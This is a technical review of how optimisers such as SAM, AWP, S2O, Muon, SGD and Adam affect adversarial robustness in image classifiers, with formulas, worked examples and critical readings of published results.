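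4. Return to θ and take an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient.

This requires four network passes, compared with two for ordinary training and 16 for adversarial training with PGD-7.

Suppose two minima have the same ordinary training loss, but the curvature in weight space is 100 at one and 1 at the other. Shifting the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 at the first and by only 0.005 at the second, so SAM's objective is lower at the second.

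That objective looks much like the one for adversarial training:

$$\text{SAM:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(\theta+v,\,x,\,y)\Big]$$

$$\text{Adversarial training:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

SAM's inner maximisation is a one-step attack like FGSM, except that it perturbs the weights instead of the input. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, argue that this resemblance explains why SAM improves robustness.

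### A linear layer, and where the analogy stops

Take a layer that computes z = Wx. An input perturbation δ changes z by Wδ, and a weight perturbation V changes it by Vx. Later layers receive only z, so the two perturbations have the same effect whenever Vx = Wδ. The smallest weight change that achieves this is

$$V = \frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad \|V\| = \frac{\|W\delta\|}{\|x\|}.$$

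For a layer with a single output, let the weights be W = (2, 1), the input image x = (3, 4) and the input perturbation δ = (0.1, 0.1). The perturbation raises the output by 0.3. Changing the weights by (0.036, 0.048) also raises it by 0.3, and that change is only 0.06 long. If the loss on this image stays low for every weight change up to that length, the attack fails.

However, this argument holds only if the loss stays low for each image separately. SAM applies one weight shift to a whole batch, and a shift that raises the loss on one image may lower it on another. The average loss can therefore be flat even though individual images are vulnerable. Adversarial training, by contrast, gives each image its own perturbation.

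Convolutional layers weaken the analogy further. They apply the same small filter at every position, so changing the filter cannot reproduce an attack that alters each part of the image differently. The attacker's change also passes through earlier layers before it reaches deeper ones, and those earlier layers may magnify it many times, so a network can tolerate small weight changes in a late layer and still be sensitive to small changes in the image.

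### One robust feature and many weak ones

Zhang and colleagues studied how SAM affects robustness in a model simple enough to solve. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Small perturbations cannot change its sign, so it is robust. Each of the other n features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Each is only weakly correlated with the label, but together they are useful for predicting it. An attacker who shifts each of them by ε against the label changes their mean from ηy to (η − ε)y.

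A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. How much it relies on the robust feature is measurable as the ratio

$$W_R = \frac{w_1}{w_2+\dots+w_{n+1}} .$$

Ordinary training, which here means choosing the weights with the highest clean accuracy, gives

$$W_R^{*} = \frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}.$$

Adversarial training replaces η with the weakened signal:

$$W_R^{\mathrm{AT}} = \frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n(\eta-\varepsilon)} .$$

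This multiplies the ratio by η/(η − ε). For SAM with a small weight perturbation ρ, Zhang and colleagues derive

$$W_R^{\mathrm{SAM}} \approx W_R^{*}\left(1+\tfrac{2}{3}\rho^2\right).$$

SAM moves w₁ in the right direction because clean accuracy falls more slowly when w₁ is above its optimum than when it is below. Allowing for errors in both directions therefore puts w₁ slightly above the optimum. But the gain depends on ρ², while the gain from adversarial training is roughly proportional to ε when ε is small. The published derivation also omits a factor of 1/(2n) from an exponent, and restoring it reduces the relative gain to ρ²/(3n).

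With p = 0.95, η = 0.1 and n = 100, the ratio rises by the following amounts:

| Perturbation size (ε or ρ) | Adversarial training | SAM, published formula | SAM, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 0.007% | 0.00003% |
| 0.02 | 25% | 0.027% | 0.00013% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.17% | 0.0008% |

At a perturbation size of 0.05, adversarial training raises accuracy under attack from 93.5% to 95.0% and lowers clean accuracy from 96.0% to 95.1%. SAM changes neither figure by more than about 0.01 points, even with the published formula.

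Comparing equal values of ε and ρ is somewhat arbitrary, because ε measures a change in the inputs and ρ measures a change in a weight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAM needs a much larger perturbation for the same effect. Their formula gives a ρ of about 0.41 to match adversarial training at ε = 0.01. The corrected formula gives about 5.8, which is too large for the formula's underlying approximation to be reliable.

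The proof also perturbs only w₁, whereas SAM perturbs all the weights. The model gives a reason to expect some benefit from SAM but does not explain a benefit as large as the one in the experiments.

### Results at small radii

Zhang and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results of three runs. They tested it with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255 and with PGD-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255:

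| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 | PGD-10, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 37.9% |
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 46.2% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 95.5% | 48.1% | 51.3% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 56.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 84.1% |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimiser, moves all the weights along the batch gradient with one shared learning rate. Compared with SGD, SAM at ρ = 0.4 gained 20 points of robust accuracy without losing clean accuracy. Adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks gained 53 points and lost about five points of clean accuracy.

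Gradient masking does not seem to explain the gain. At the same ℓ2 radius, SAM at ρ = 0.4 scored 58.6% under PGD-10, and switching to AutoAttack lowered its score by 6.8 points. The same switch lowered the SGD network's score by 9.8 points. If SAM's gain came mainly from gradient masking, we would expect its score to drop more than SGD's.

However, these are very small perturbations. An ℓ2 radius of 32/255 is about 0.125, a quarter of the usual 0.5, and the ℓ∞ radius is an eighth of the usual 8/255. The adversarially trained networks had prepared for the full radii. (Adversarial training at similarly small radii gives up less clean accuracy, so it is a fairer rival to SAM.)

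An earlier version of the work, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, shows how quickly the benefit fades. These are its results for CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 28.3% | 6.5% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 70.1% | 60.3% | 50.6% |

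Doubling the radius cut the SAM network's robust accuracy by more than three quarters and the adversarially trained network's by about a sixth. Even the larger radius is only a quarter of the standard one.

Wei and colleagues measured 36.2% robust accuracy with SAM at an ℓ2 radius of 0.125, compared with 21.2% for ordinary training. Srinivas and colleagues tested a gradient penalty on the same images and found a larger gain, 22 points, at a larger radius and with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different training set-ups. Even so, the gradient penalty can evidently also add some robustness while keeping clean accuracy, but SAM has the advantage of raising clean accuracy.

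The size of SAM's benefit is also uncertain. For ρ = 0.3, one table in the paper by Zhang and colleagues lists 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while another, which compares SAM with its variants, lists 57.8%. Clean accuracy is 95.4% in both. The lower figure is more plausible because the same network scored 53.5% under PGD-10, a weaker attack at the same radius. The second table also lists 58.4% for ρ = 0.5, but there is no matching PGD result to check it against.

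On other architectures, the gain was much smaller:

| Network | SGD | SAM | Adversarial, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 31.7% | 43.6% | 81.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 39.6% | 42.0% | 79.7% |
| DeiT (a vision transformer) | 21.3% | 24.2% | 51.9% |

SAM added 11.9 points on PreActResNet-18, but only 2.4 on the WideResNet and 2.9 on DeiT. The paper gives the radius for this comparison as 1/255, but the SGD and SAM figures for PreActResNet-18 match those for an ℓ2 radius of 32/255 and ρ = 0.1. If the other networks also used ρ = 0.1, a larger ρ might have helped them more. DeiT is also a poor test because it reached only about 69% clean accuracy.

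SAM also gives a real but limited gain on harder image datasets. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 11.4% with SGD to 25.4% with SAM at ρ = 0.4. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it rose from 2.5% to 10.3%, while ℓ2 adversarial training reached 32.8%. Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was much higher with SAM, at 57.9% compared with 41.6% for adversarial training.

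Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews. SAM lowered the success rate of one word-replacement attack from 22.7% to 17.1%, and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%. Adding adversarial examples to the training data helped against the attack that produced them but not reliably against the other. This baseline is weaker than standard adversarial training because it does not generate new examples against the current network at each step.

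### Why SGD gives more robust networks than Adam

How much SAM appears to help depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-10, Adam's clean accuracy was only 0.6 points below SGD's, but its robust accuracy was less than half of SGD's. The introduction to Zhang and colleagues' paper compares SAM with Adam on CIFAR-100, where the gain is 22 points, but the gain over SGD is 14 points.

*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared SGD with Adam and RMSProp, another adaptive optimiser, and found the same gap on seven datasets. Clean accuracy was similar for all three. Averaged over random noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks, SGD's accuracy on altered images exceeded Adam's by 3.5 percentage points on house numbers, the smallest gap, and by 16.4 on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, the largest.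 Including random noise in the average makes all the networks look more robust than they would under attacks alone.

Their explanation starts with parts of an image that a classifier can ignore. The discrete cosine transform splits an image into patterns ranging from broad changes in brightness to fine checkerboards. When the researchers removed more than half of these patterns from the training images, either the faintest or the finest, accuracy on the original test images hardly changed. Training therefore does little to make the network handle those patterns safely.

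They then added noise to test images, one frequency band at a time, with the same overall strength in each band. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally. Noise in higher bands barely hurt the SGD networks but could badly hurt the others. On CIFAR-100, Adam and RMSProp networks were especially vulnerable to noise in the middle and upper-middle bands.

A linear model with two inputs shows how the optimiser can cause this. Suppose every training input has the form (3a, a) and the correct output is 10a. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 10 fit the data perfectly. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves along the data direction (3, 1) and ends at weights (3, 1). Sign gradient descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves both weights equally and ends near (2.5, 2.5).

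Both models classify all the training data correctly. But an ℓ2 attacker can change a linear model's output by up to ε times the length of its weight vector, and that length is 3.16 for gradient descent and 3.54 for sign gradient descent. The extra length lies in the direction (1, −3), along which the training inputs never vary. Gradient descent leaves the weight vector's component in that direction unchanged, while sign gradient descent adds to it, and the training loss has no gradient in that direction to reverse the change.

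Gradient descent's advantage depends on the attacker's norm. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the relevant quantity is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 4 for gradient descent and 5 for sign gradient descent. For an ℓ1 attacker, it is the largest absolute weight, which is 3 for gradient descent and 2.5 for sign gradient descent, so the order reverses. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already shown, for a learning problem that Wilson and colleagues constructed in 2017, that SGD's solution is more robust to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks than that of adaptive methods.

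Ma, Pan and Farahmand worked out a three-input version in detail. Under their theory, for one set of values, sign gradient descent should give an adversarial loss between 1.04 and 1.15 times that of gradient descent. The measured ratio was 1.146, within the predicted range, though the effect in this example is modest.

For deep networks, they multiplied together bounds on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. The product was smallest for SGD on all seven datasets, as the theory suggests, but its size was a poor guide to robustness. On CIFAR-100, SGD's product was only about 3% lower than Adam's (40.4 against 41.9), yet its average accuracy on altered images was more than 10 points higher.

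They also trained without weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. Weight decay might have closed the gap between the optimisers by removing the leftover weights that cause it in the theory, but Zhang and colleagues used it and still found SGD far ahead of Adam. The difference therefore seems to persist under normal training, even if the linear model explains only part of it.

### Do flat weights guarantee robustness?

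SAM's appeal as a defence depends on flat weights making predictions stable, but the converse is easier to prove. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* proves, under idealised assumptions, that training on altered inputs guarantees a flat region around the resulting weights, with a size proportional to how far the inputs move. This result does not establish that flat weights produce robustness.

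Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied the direction that matters for SAM. They split the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of features φ(x), and a final linear layer with weights w. Their measure of sharpness is

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_w),$$

where H_w is the Hessian of the loss with respect to w, and Tr adds up its diagonal entries. Multiplying by ‖w‖² makes the measure immune to the trick of enlarging one layer and shrinking the next.

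Their proof extends the linear-layer argument to the whole network:

1. An ℓ2 attack of size ε moves the features by at most Λε, where Λ is the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which it can magnify a change in the image.
2. Because the final layer is linear, some change to w has the same effect on the scores as the change in the features.
3. Expanding the loss in w then limits how much the attack can raise it.

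At a minimum of the loss, the rise is at most

$$\frac{\Lambda^2\kappa}{2r^2}\,\varepsilon^2+\frac{km\Lambda^6}{24r^3}\,\varepsilon^3 ,$$

where r is the smallest length of the feature vector, k the number of classes and m the number of features.

Reducing κ shrinks the first term but not the second. Even with κ = 0, the bound guarantees a loss increase below τ only up to a radius of

$$\frac{r}{\Lambda^2}\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{km}\right)^{1/3}.$$

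With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1 and τ = 0.1, the radius is 0.078 if Λ = 1 but only 0.00078 if Λ = 10. Flatness in the final layer does not limit Λ, so the feature extractor can still be highly sensitive to the image.

Walter and colleagues do not present the bound as a practical certificate. The bound also leaves out a first-order term, which disappears only if the loss on that image is at a minimum. With cross-entropy, this happens only in the limit of complete confidence, where κ is also zero. For real networks, the result is more useful for explaining how flatness could help than for measuring how much it does.

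The formula for κ reveals a more serious problem. For cross-entropy, it is

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\varphi(x)\|^2\sum_i p_i(1-p_i),$$

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. The correct label does not appear. With two classes, the sum is 0.18 when the network gives one of them a probability of 0.9, and 0.002 when the probability is 0.999, whether or not that class is right. A confident mistake therefore looks just as flat as a confident correct answer.

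Walter and colleagues observed this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They measured κ after each step of PGD-10 attacks at 8/255. κ rose sharply to a peak near the decision boundary, where the network was least certain. It then fell almost to zero as the attack moved into a region where the network was confidently wrong.

In another experiment, they made the network flatter by multiplying its final-layer weights by up to 50. Along the path of a weak ℓ2 attack of size 0.025, a twentieth of the usual radius, the loss stayed almost constant at first, then rose abruptly. Images with lower sharpness had wider flat regions, as the theory predicts, but the regions were too narrow to stop attacks from changing the predicted label.

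Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes no decision, so this kind of flattening cannot make a network more robust. SAM can also change which features the network learns. Walter and colleagues tested no SAM-trained networks, so their results do not contradict the gains that Zhang and colleagues measured, but they do show that a flatter loss does not prove robustness. In their theory, flat weights protect only a small region around each image, which fits how quickly SAM's robust accuracy falls between 1/255 and 2/255.

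## The case for changing the optimiser within adversarial training

SAM on clean images makes networks more robust mainly at small radii. Other work keeps the attack in every training step and changes only how the optimiser uses the attacked batch. The attack determines which errors the network learns to correct, but many sets of weights fit the attacked training images about equally well, and some do much better than others on new images, as robust overfitting shows. A better optimiser might find weights that stay robust on new images.

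### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang introduced adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) in 2020. It adds a second attack, aimed at the weights, to the usual attack on the images:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

A training step runs as follows.

1. Hold the weights at θ and attack each image in the batch with PGD.
2. Keep the attacked images as they are, and move the weights in the direction that raises their average loss. The shift in each layer may not exceed a fixed fraction of the length of that layer's weights.
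3. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights θ + v, using the same attacked images.
4. Return to θ and update the weights with that gradient.

In AWP, each image gets its own perturbation δ, and the whole batch shares one weight shift v. Running SAM on an attacked batch is almost the same procedure. The main difference is that SAM limits the length of the shift across all the weights together, while AWP limits each layer's shift separately, in proportion to the length of that layer's weights. With a limit of 0.5%, for example, a layer whose weights have length 20 may shift by up to 0.1.

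AWP has continued to improve robustness in later tests. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) combined it with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack at 8/255, rose from 48.6% to 51.7% on a ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 56.2% on a WideResNet-34-10. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the ResNet and rose by one point on the WideResNet.

The gain from adding AWP to plain adversarial training depends heavily on when training stops. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports that ResNet-18 networks trained for a full 150-epoch schedule reached 37.2% robust accuracy without AWP and 45.7% with it. Early stopping raised these figures to 45.4% and 46.4%, which cut AWP's lead from 8.5 points to one, or ten of the 1,000 images tested. Most of AWP's benefit in this test came from preventing the decline in robust accuracy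 late in training, which early stopping also prevents.

### Flat robust losses and robust generalisation

AWP assumes that a flatter loss in weight space helps robustness to carry over to new images. The loss in question is the robust loss, measured on attacked images. Stutz and colleagues tested the assumption by measuring how much this loss rises when the weights shift at random:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta+v,x+\delta,y)\Big]-\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

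They drew ten random shifts per network, each up to half the length of every layer's weights. They generated new adversarial examples for each shifted network, because examples made for the original weights would have underestimated the loss. They also measured a worst case by searching for the most damaging shift and images together. In this search they limited the shift to 0.075% of the length of each layer's weights, because the loss rises very quickly in the worst directions.

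Across all their models, higher average-case sharpness went with higher robust loss on test images, with a correlation of 0.85. Both also rose together within a single run once robust overfitting began. The correlation for worst-case sharpness was only 0.54, which is awkward for AWP because the worst case is what it tries to reduce. (Stutz and colleagues caution that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the permitted size of the shift, which makes it harder to compare between methods.)

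These are some of their results, with error rates converted to robust accuracies under AutoAttack. Lower sharpness means a flatter loss. The sharpness figures come from networks trained to the end.

| Change to adversarial training | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust accuracy, end of training | Robust accuracy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 6.48 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
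| AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat regions) | 0.28 | 1.80 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen image distortions) | 0.49 | 0.69 | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| SiLU activations | 1.71 | 4.20 | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

The table gives several reasons to doubt that flatness causes robustness. Entropy-SGD is designed to find flat weights, and it produced the flattest average-case loss in the table, but with early stopping it was less robust than plain adversarial training. AutoAugment alters only the images, yet it matched AWP's robustness and produced a much flatter worst-case loss. Networks with SiLU had a sharper average-case loss than the baseline but were slightly more robust.

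Robust overfitting could cause both the sharpness and the poor robustness. Stutz and colleagues sorted the methods into three groups by robust accuracy at the end of training, when the best group averaged 45.7% and the worst 39.0%. With early stopping, those same groups averaged 46.4% and 45.6%, and the middle group was lowest at 44.0%. Early stopping also led to weights where the loss was flatter, so flatness may still be part of the mechanism. But the same pattern would appear if overfitting reduced robustness in some other way and sharpened the loss as a side effect.

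Confidence is another possible cause of both high robust loss and high sharpness. Suppose a two-class network gets an attacked image wrong by a score margin of 2, which gives a loss of 2.13. A weight shift that widens the margin to 3 raises the loss by 0.92. Doubling the final layer's weights doubles every score without changing any decision, but the loss becomes 4.02 and the same proportional shift raises it by 1.98. Robust loss and sharpness have both roughly doubled, while robust accuracy is the same. Stutz and colleagues noticed a related effect in their own data. When robust loss was above about 2.3, which is the loss of a random guess among ten classes, lowering it had little effect on the number of errors.

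Later studies found weaker links. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, cite work in which flatness measures correlated poorly with robust generalisation, and in which sharper weights sometimes had a smaller gap between training and test robustness. They argue that curvature means little without the size of the weights. Their index adds up, over the layers k,

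$$\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\;\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)},$$

where ‖W_k‖_F is the length of the layer's weights and H_k the Hessian of the robust loss with respect to them. Like Walter and colleagues' sharpness measure, the index is unaffected by enlarging one layer and shrinking the next.

The index comes from a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits the gap between training and test performance by considering the effect of random shifts in the weights. For shifts of variance σ², the bound contains one term proportional to ‖W_k‖²/σ² and another equal to σ² Tr(H_k). Minimising their sum over σ² gives the product above. Xu and Zhang report that the index closely follows the robust generalisation gap during adversarial training. This is a correlation, and the gap is not the same as robustness, since a network that does equally badly on training and test images has no gap.

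### Penalising correlated weights

Jin and colleagues start from a similar bound but allow the random shifts in different weights to be correlated, whereas earlier bounds assumed they were independent. This adds terms that depend on the shifts' correlation matrix R. The bound tightens when R has a larger determinant and when the related matrices for each layer's rows and columns have smaller spectral norms (largest singular values).

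If the shifts in two weights have correlation r, their correlation matrix R has determinant 1 − r² and spectral norm 1 + |r|. Reducing r from 0.8 to 0 raises the determinant from 0.36 to 1 and lowers the spectral norm from 1.8 to 1. It also lowers the sum of the squared entries of R, which is 2 + 2r², from 3.28 to 2, so a penalty on that sum moves the determinant and the spectral norm in the right directions. Second-order statistics optimisation (S2O) is a penalty of this kind. It leaves the attack on the images unchanged.

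Calculating R exactly would be far too expensive for a real network, so Jin and colleagues approximate it.

1. Treat the covariance of the weight shifts as the inverse of the Hessian with respect to the weights.
2. Split each layer's Hessian into one factor that describes the layer's inputs and another that describes the curvature of the loss with respect to its outputs.
3. Keep only the input factor. Average the products of every pair of inputs over the batch, invert the resulting matrix and rescale its diagonal to 1.
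4. Add the squared entries of this matrix to the training loss, once for clean images and once for attacked ones, with weight α.

In the experiments, S2O applies the penalty only to the last layer, so in practice it discourages correlations between that layer's input features. Deriving the penalty from the bound requires so many approximations that the argument for S2O has to depend mostly on the experiments.

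Each row below compares a method with and without S2O on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255. AR-AT is a form of adversarial training designed to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

| Network | Method | Without S2O | With S2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES and AWP | 51.7% | 52.4% |
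| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES and AWP | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AR-AT | 50.8% | 53.2% |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | Plain adversarial training | 48.3% | 49.0% |

Most of S2O's gains in robust accuracy are around one point, smaller than AWP's gains over TRADES, and S2O slightly reduced robust accuracy on the strongest network in the table. Clean accuracy usually rose a little. The results also depend on α, and reducing the generalisation gap did not always make the network more robust. On the ResNet-18, raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under PGD-20 from 6.4 to 5.1 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 46.5%. This was below plain adversarial training, although accuracy under PGD-20 was 1.5 points above it.

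### How Muon updates the weights

Muon, an optimiser from 2024, adds no penalty and shifts no weights. It changes the shape of each update. Any matrix stretches its inputs by different factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. Muon makes all of them equal in the update. For a weight matrix W with current gradient G, learning rate η and weight decay λ, it computes

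$$M_t=\mu M_{t-1}+G_t,\qquad W_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)W_t-\eta\,\mathrm{polar}(M_t).$$

M is a running sum of recent gradients, and μ controls how quickly old ones fade. The polar factor of M keeps its singular vectors but sets every non-zero singular value to 1.

Suppose M is a 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 0.3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. SGD would move the weights ten times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves them equally far in both. To avoid a costly exact calculation, it first divides M by its total length and then repeats the step

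$$X\leftarrow \tfrac32X-\tfrac12XX^{\top}X$$

a small, fixed number of times. In the example, the singular values start at 0.995 and 0.0995. After five repetitions the smaller one has reached 0.66, and after eight it is 0.998.

AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step, also evens out the sizes of the updates, but for each weight individually. Adam had produced less robust networks than SGD in ordinary training, which raised the question of whether Muon would too.

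### Muon, SAM, SGD and AdamW compared

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared the optimisers on two vision transformers and three convolutional networks. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs against ten-step APGD, AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD, and added SAM with ρ = 0.05 on two of the networks. These results are for a WideResNet-34-10 trained with ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. The "best" checkpoint is the one with the highest ℓ∞ robust accuracy on a small validation set.

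| Optimiser | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 83.2% | 46.7% | 43.8% |
| SAM | 80.5% | 46.1% | 46.2% |
| SGD | 80.0% | 44.1% | 37.2% |
| AdamW | 69.9% | 42.5% | 41.4% |

Although Muon had the best peak, SAM trained most steadily. SAM lost nothing between its best and last checkpoints, while Muon lost about three points and SGD almost seven. This is the study's clearest support for the idea that an optimiser can help adversarial training generalise.

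The paper is unclear about which attack produced these figures. Its default evaluation attack is APGD, but a separate comparison reports the same figures for Muon, SGD and AdamW under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is stronger than APGD alone, so identical results for three networks would be surprising. The figures are also about two to three points below the same networks' results under 100-step PGD, which suggests AutoAttack is the correct label. The AutoAttack comparison does not include SAM.

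The weak baselines are a bigger problem. Greater width normally helps adversarial training, but the SGD-trained networks became less robust as they got larger, falling from 45.8% on a ResNet-18 variant to 44.1% on the WideResNet-34-10 and 41.1% on the WideResNet-34-20. Jin and colleagues list an AutoAttack result of 53.42% for Rice and colleagues' early-stopped WideResNet-34-20, which is 12 points above this SGD result and almost seven above Muon's 46.6% on the same architecture. Their own plain adversarial training, also with SGD, reached 47.1% on a ResNet-18, more than any optimiser achieved here on the much larger WideResNet-34-10.

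Shared hyperparameters may explain part of this. Yan and colleagues give a single initial learning rate of 1.0 for all the convolutional networks, whereas Jin and colleagues used 0.1 with SGD. Optimisers scale their steps so differently that a shared rate can suit one and handicap another. Yan and colleagues also don't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so Muon's lead of 0.6 points over SAM may be due to chance.

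SGD did better on the transformers. On ViT-B trained with ℓ∞ attacks, the best checkpoints reached 31.0% with SGD, 30.4% with Muon, 28.1% with SAM and 12.1% with AdamW, which is close to random guessing among ten classes. SGD also led Muon on the larger ViT-L, by 34.3% to 31.8%. All of these networks were weak compared with Jin and colleagues' ViT-B, which reached 48.3% using SGD, although it started from ImageNet-pretrained weights.

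The ImageNet pilot used a ResNet-50, trained on a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and tested on 2,000 images. Under ℓ∞ attacks, SGD had 22.2% accuracy, Muon 19.0% and AdamW 7.6%. Here Yan and colleagues used different learning rates, 1.0 for SGD and 0.0001 for the other two, and they suggest that Muon needs more careful tuning at this scale. Overall, the study shows that Muon is a much safer choice than AdamW for adversarial training but does not establish an advantage over well-tuned SGD.

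### What Muon's theory guarantees

Yan and colleagues attribute Muon's robustness to a limit on the weights. Every Muon update has a spectral norm of about 1, so one step can raise a layer's spectral norm by at most about the learning rate η, while weight decay λ multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ. The two effects balance at a norm of 1/λ. With their weight decay of 0.0005, the limit is 2,000, or about 2,200 after allowing for errors in the polar approximation. The largest norms they measured were between 1 and 55.

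The ceiling matters for robustness because the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much a plain feedforward network can magnify a change in its input. Their theorem guarantees that an ℓ∞ attack fails if the correct class's score leads by more than

$$\sqrt{2d}\;\varepsilon\,\prod_{\ell} B_\ell ,$$

where d is the number of inputs and B_ℓ the ceiling for layer ℓ. For a CIFAR-10 network with just two layers and ε = 8/255, the required lead is about ten million, and every further layer multiplies it by 2,000. The bound therefore certifies nothing about a real network. Yan and colleagues accept that it is not a usable certificate and present it as a guarantee that the norms cannot grow forever. But AdamW has a finite ceiling too, at its usual settings, because each entry of its update is bounded and it also applies weight decay.

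Their measurements do not support a simple link between small norms and robustness either. On the ResNet-18 variant trained with mixed attacks, AdamW had the smallest spectral norms and the lowest robust accuracy. AdamW also differed in the ratio between each layer's largest and smallest singular values, which averaged about 50, compared with about 5 for Muon and SGD. Better-balanced weight matrices may explain the higher robustness of Muon and SGD, but three optimisers on one architecture are too few to establish that.

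The theory also shows that a Muon step is well suited to lowering the training loss quickly. In the same experiment, Muon reached 40–44% accuracy under mixed attacks by epochs 10–15, when SGD was at 25–35%, but SGD later caught up. Part of Muon's early lead may be due to the learning-rate schedule, because robust accuracy under SGD tends to jump when the learning rate first falls, which was around epoch 33 here.

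### Changing the optimiser does not add robustness to other norms

With each of these optimisers, the WideResNet-34-10 remained vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks after ℓ∞ training. At an ℓ1 radius of 12, its accuracy was 4.9% with Muon, 4.4% with AdamW, 8.0% with SGD and 10.4% with SAM. This radius allows an attacker to change 12 pixel values from 0 to 1, a far larger change to each value than any used in ℓ∞ training.

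Changing the attacks used in training had a much larger effect. These are the Muon results on the same architecture, with radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The last column counts only images that the model classifies correctly under all three attacks.

| Attacks in training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 46.7% | 58.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| ℓ2 | 26.9% | 68.2% | 26.0% | 21.6% |
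| ℓ1 | 24.9% | 58.9% | 53.6% | 24.9% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 38.9% | 58.4% | 45.7% | 37.9% |

The mixed training in the last row picks one of the two norms at random for each batch. Compared with ℓ∞ training alone, it lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by about eight points and raises accuracy against all three attacks by 33 points. By comparison, the best and worst optimisers under mixed training differed by 3.5 points, with SAM first at 40.6%. Most of the remedies that Wang and colleagues list from earlier work also vary the attacks during training. S2O can improve such methods slightly, but in Jin and colleagues' test with a larger ℓ2 radius of 1.5, it raised accuracy against all three attacks only from 37.1% to 37.5%.

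ViT-B is a partial exception. After ℓ∞ training with SGD, Muon or SAM, it kept 25% to 33% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, although its ℓ∞ accuracy was much lower than the WideResNet's.

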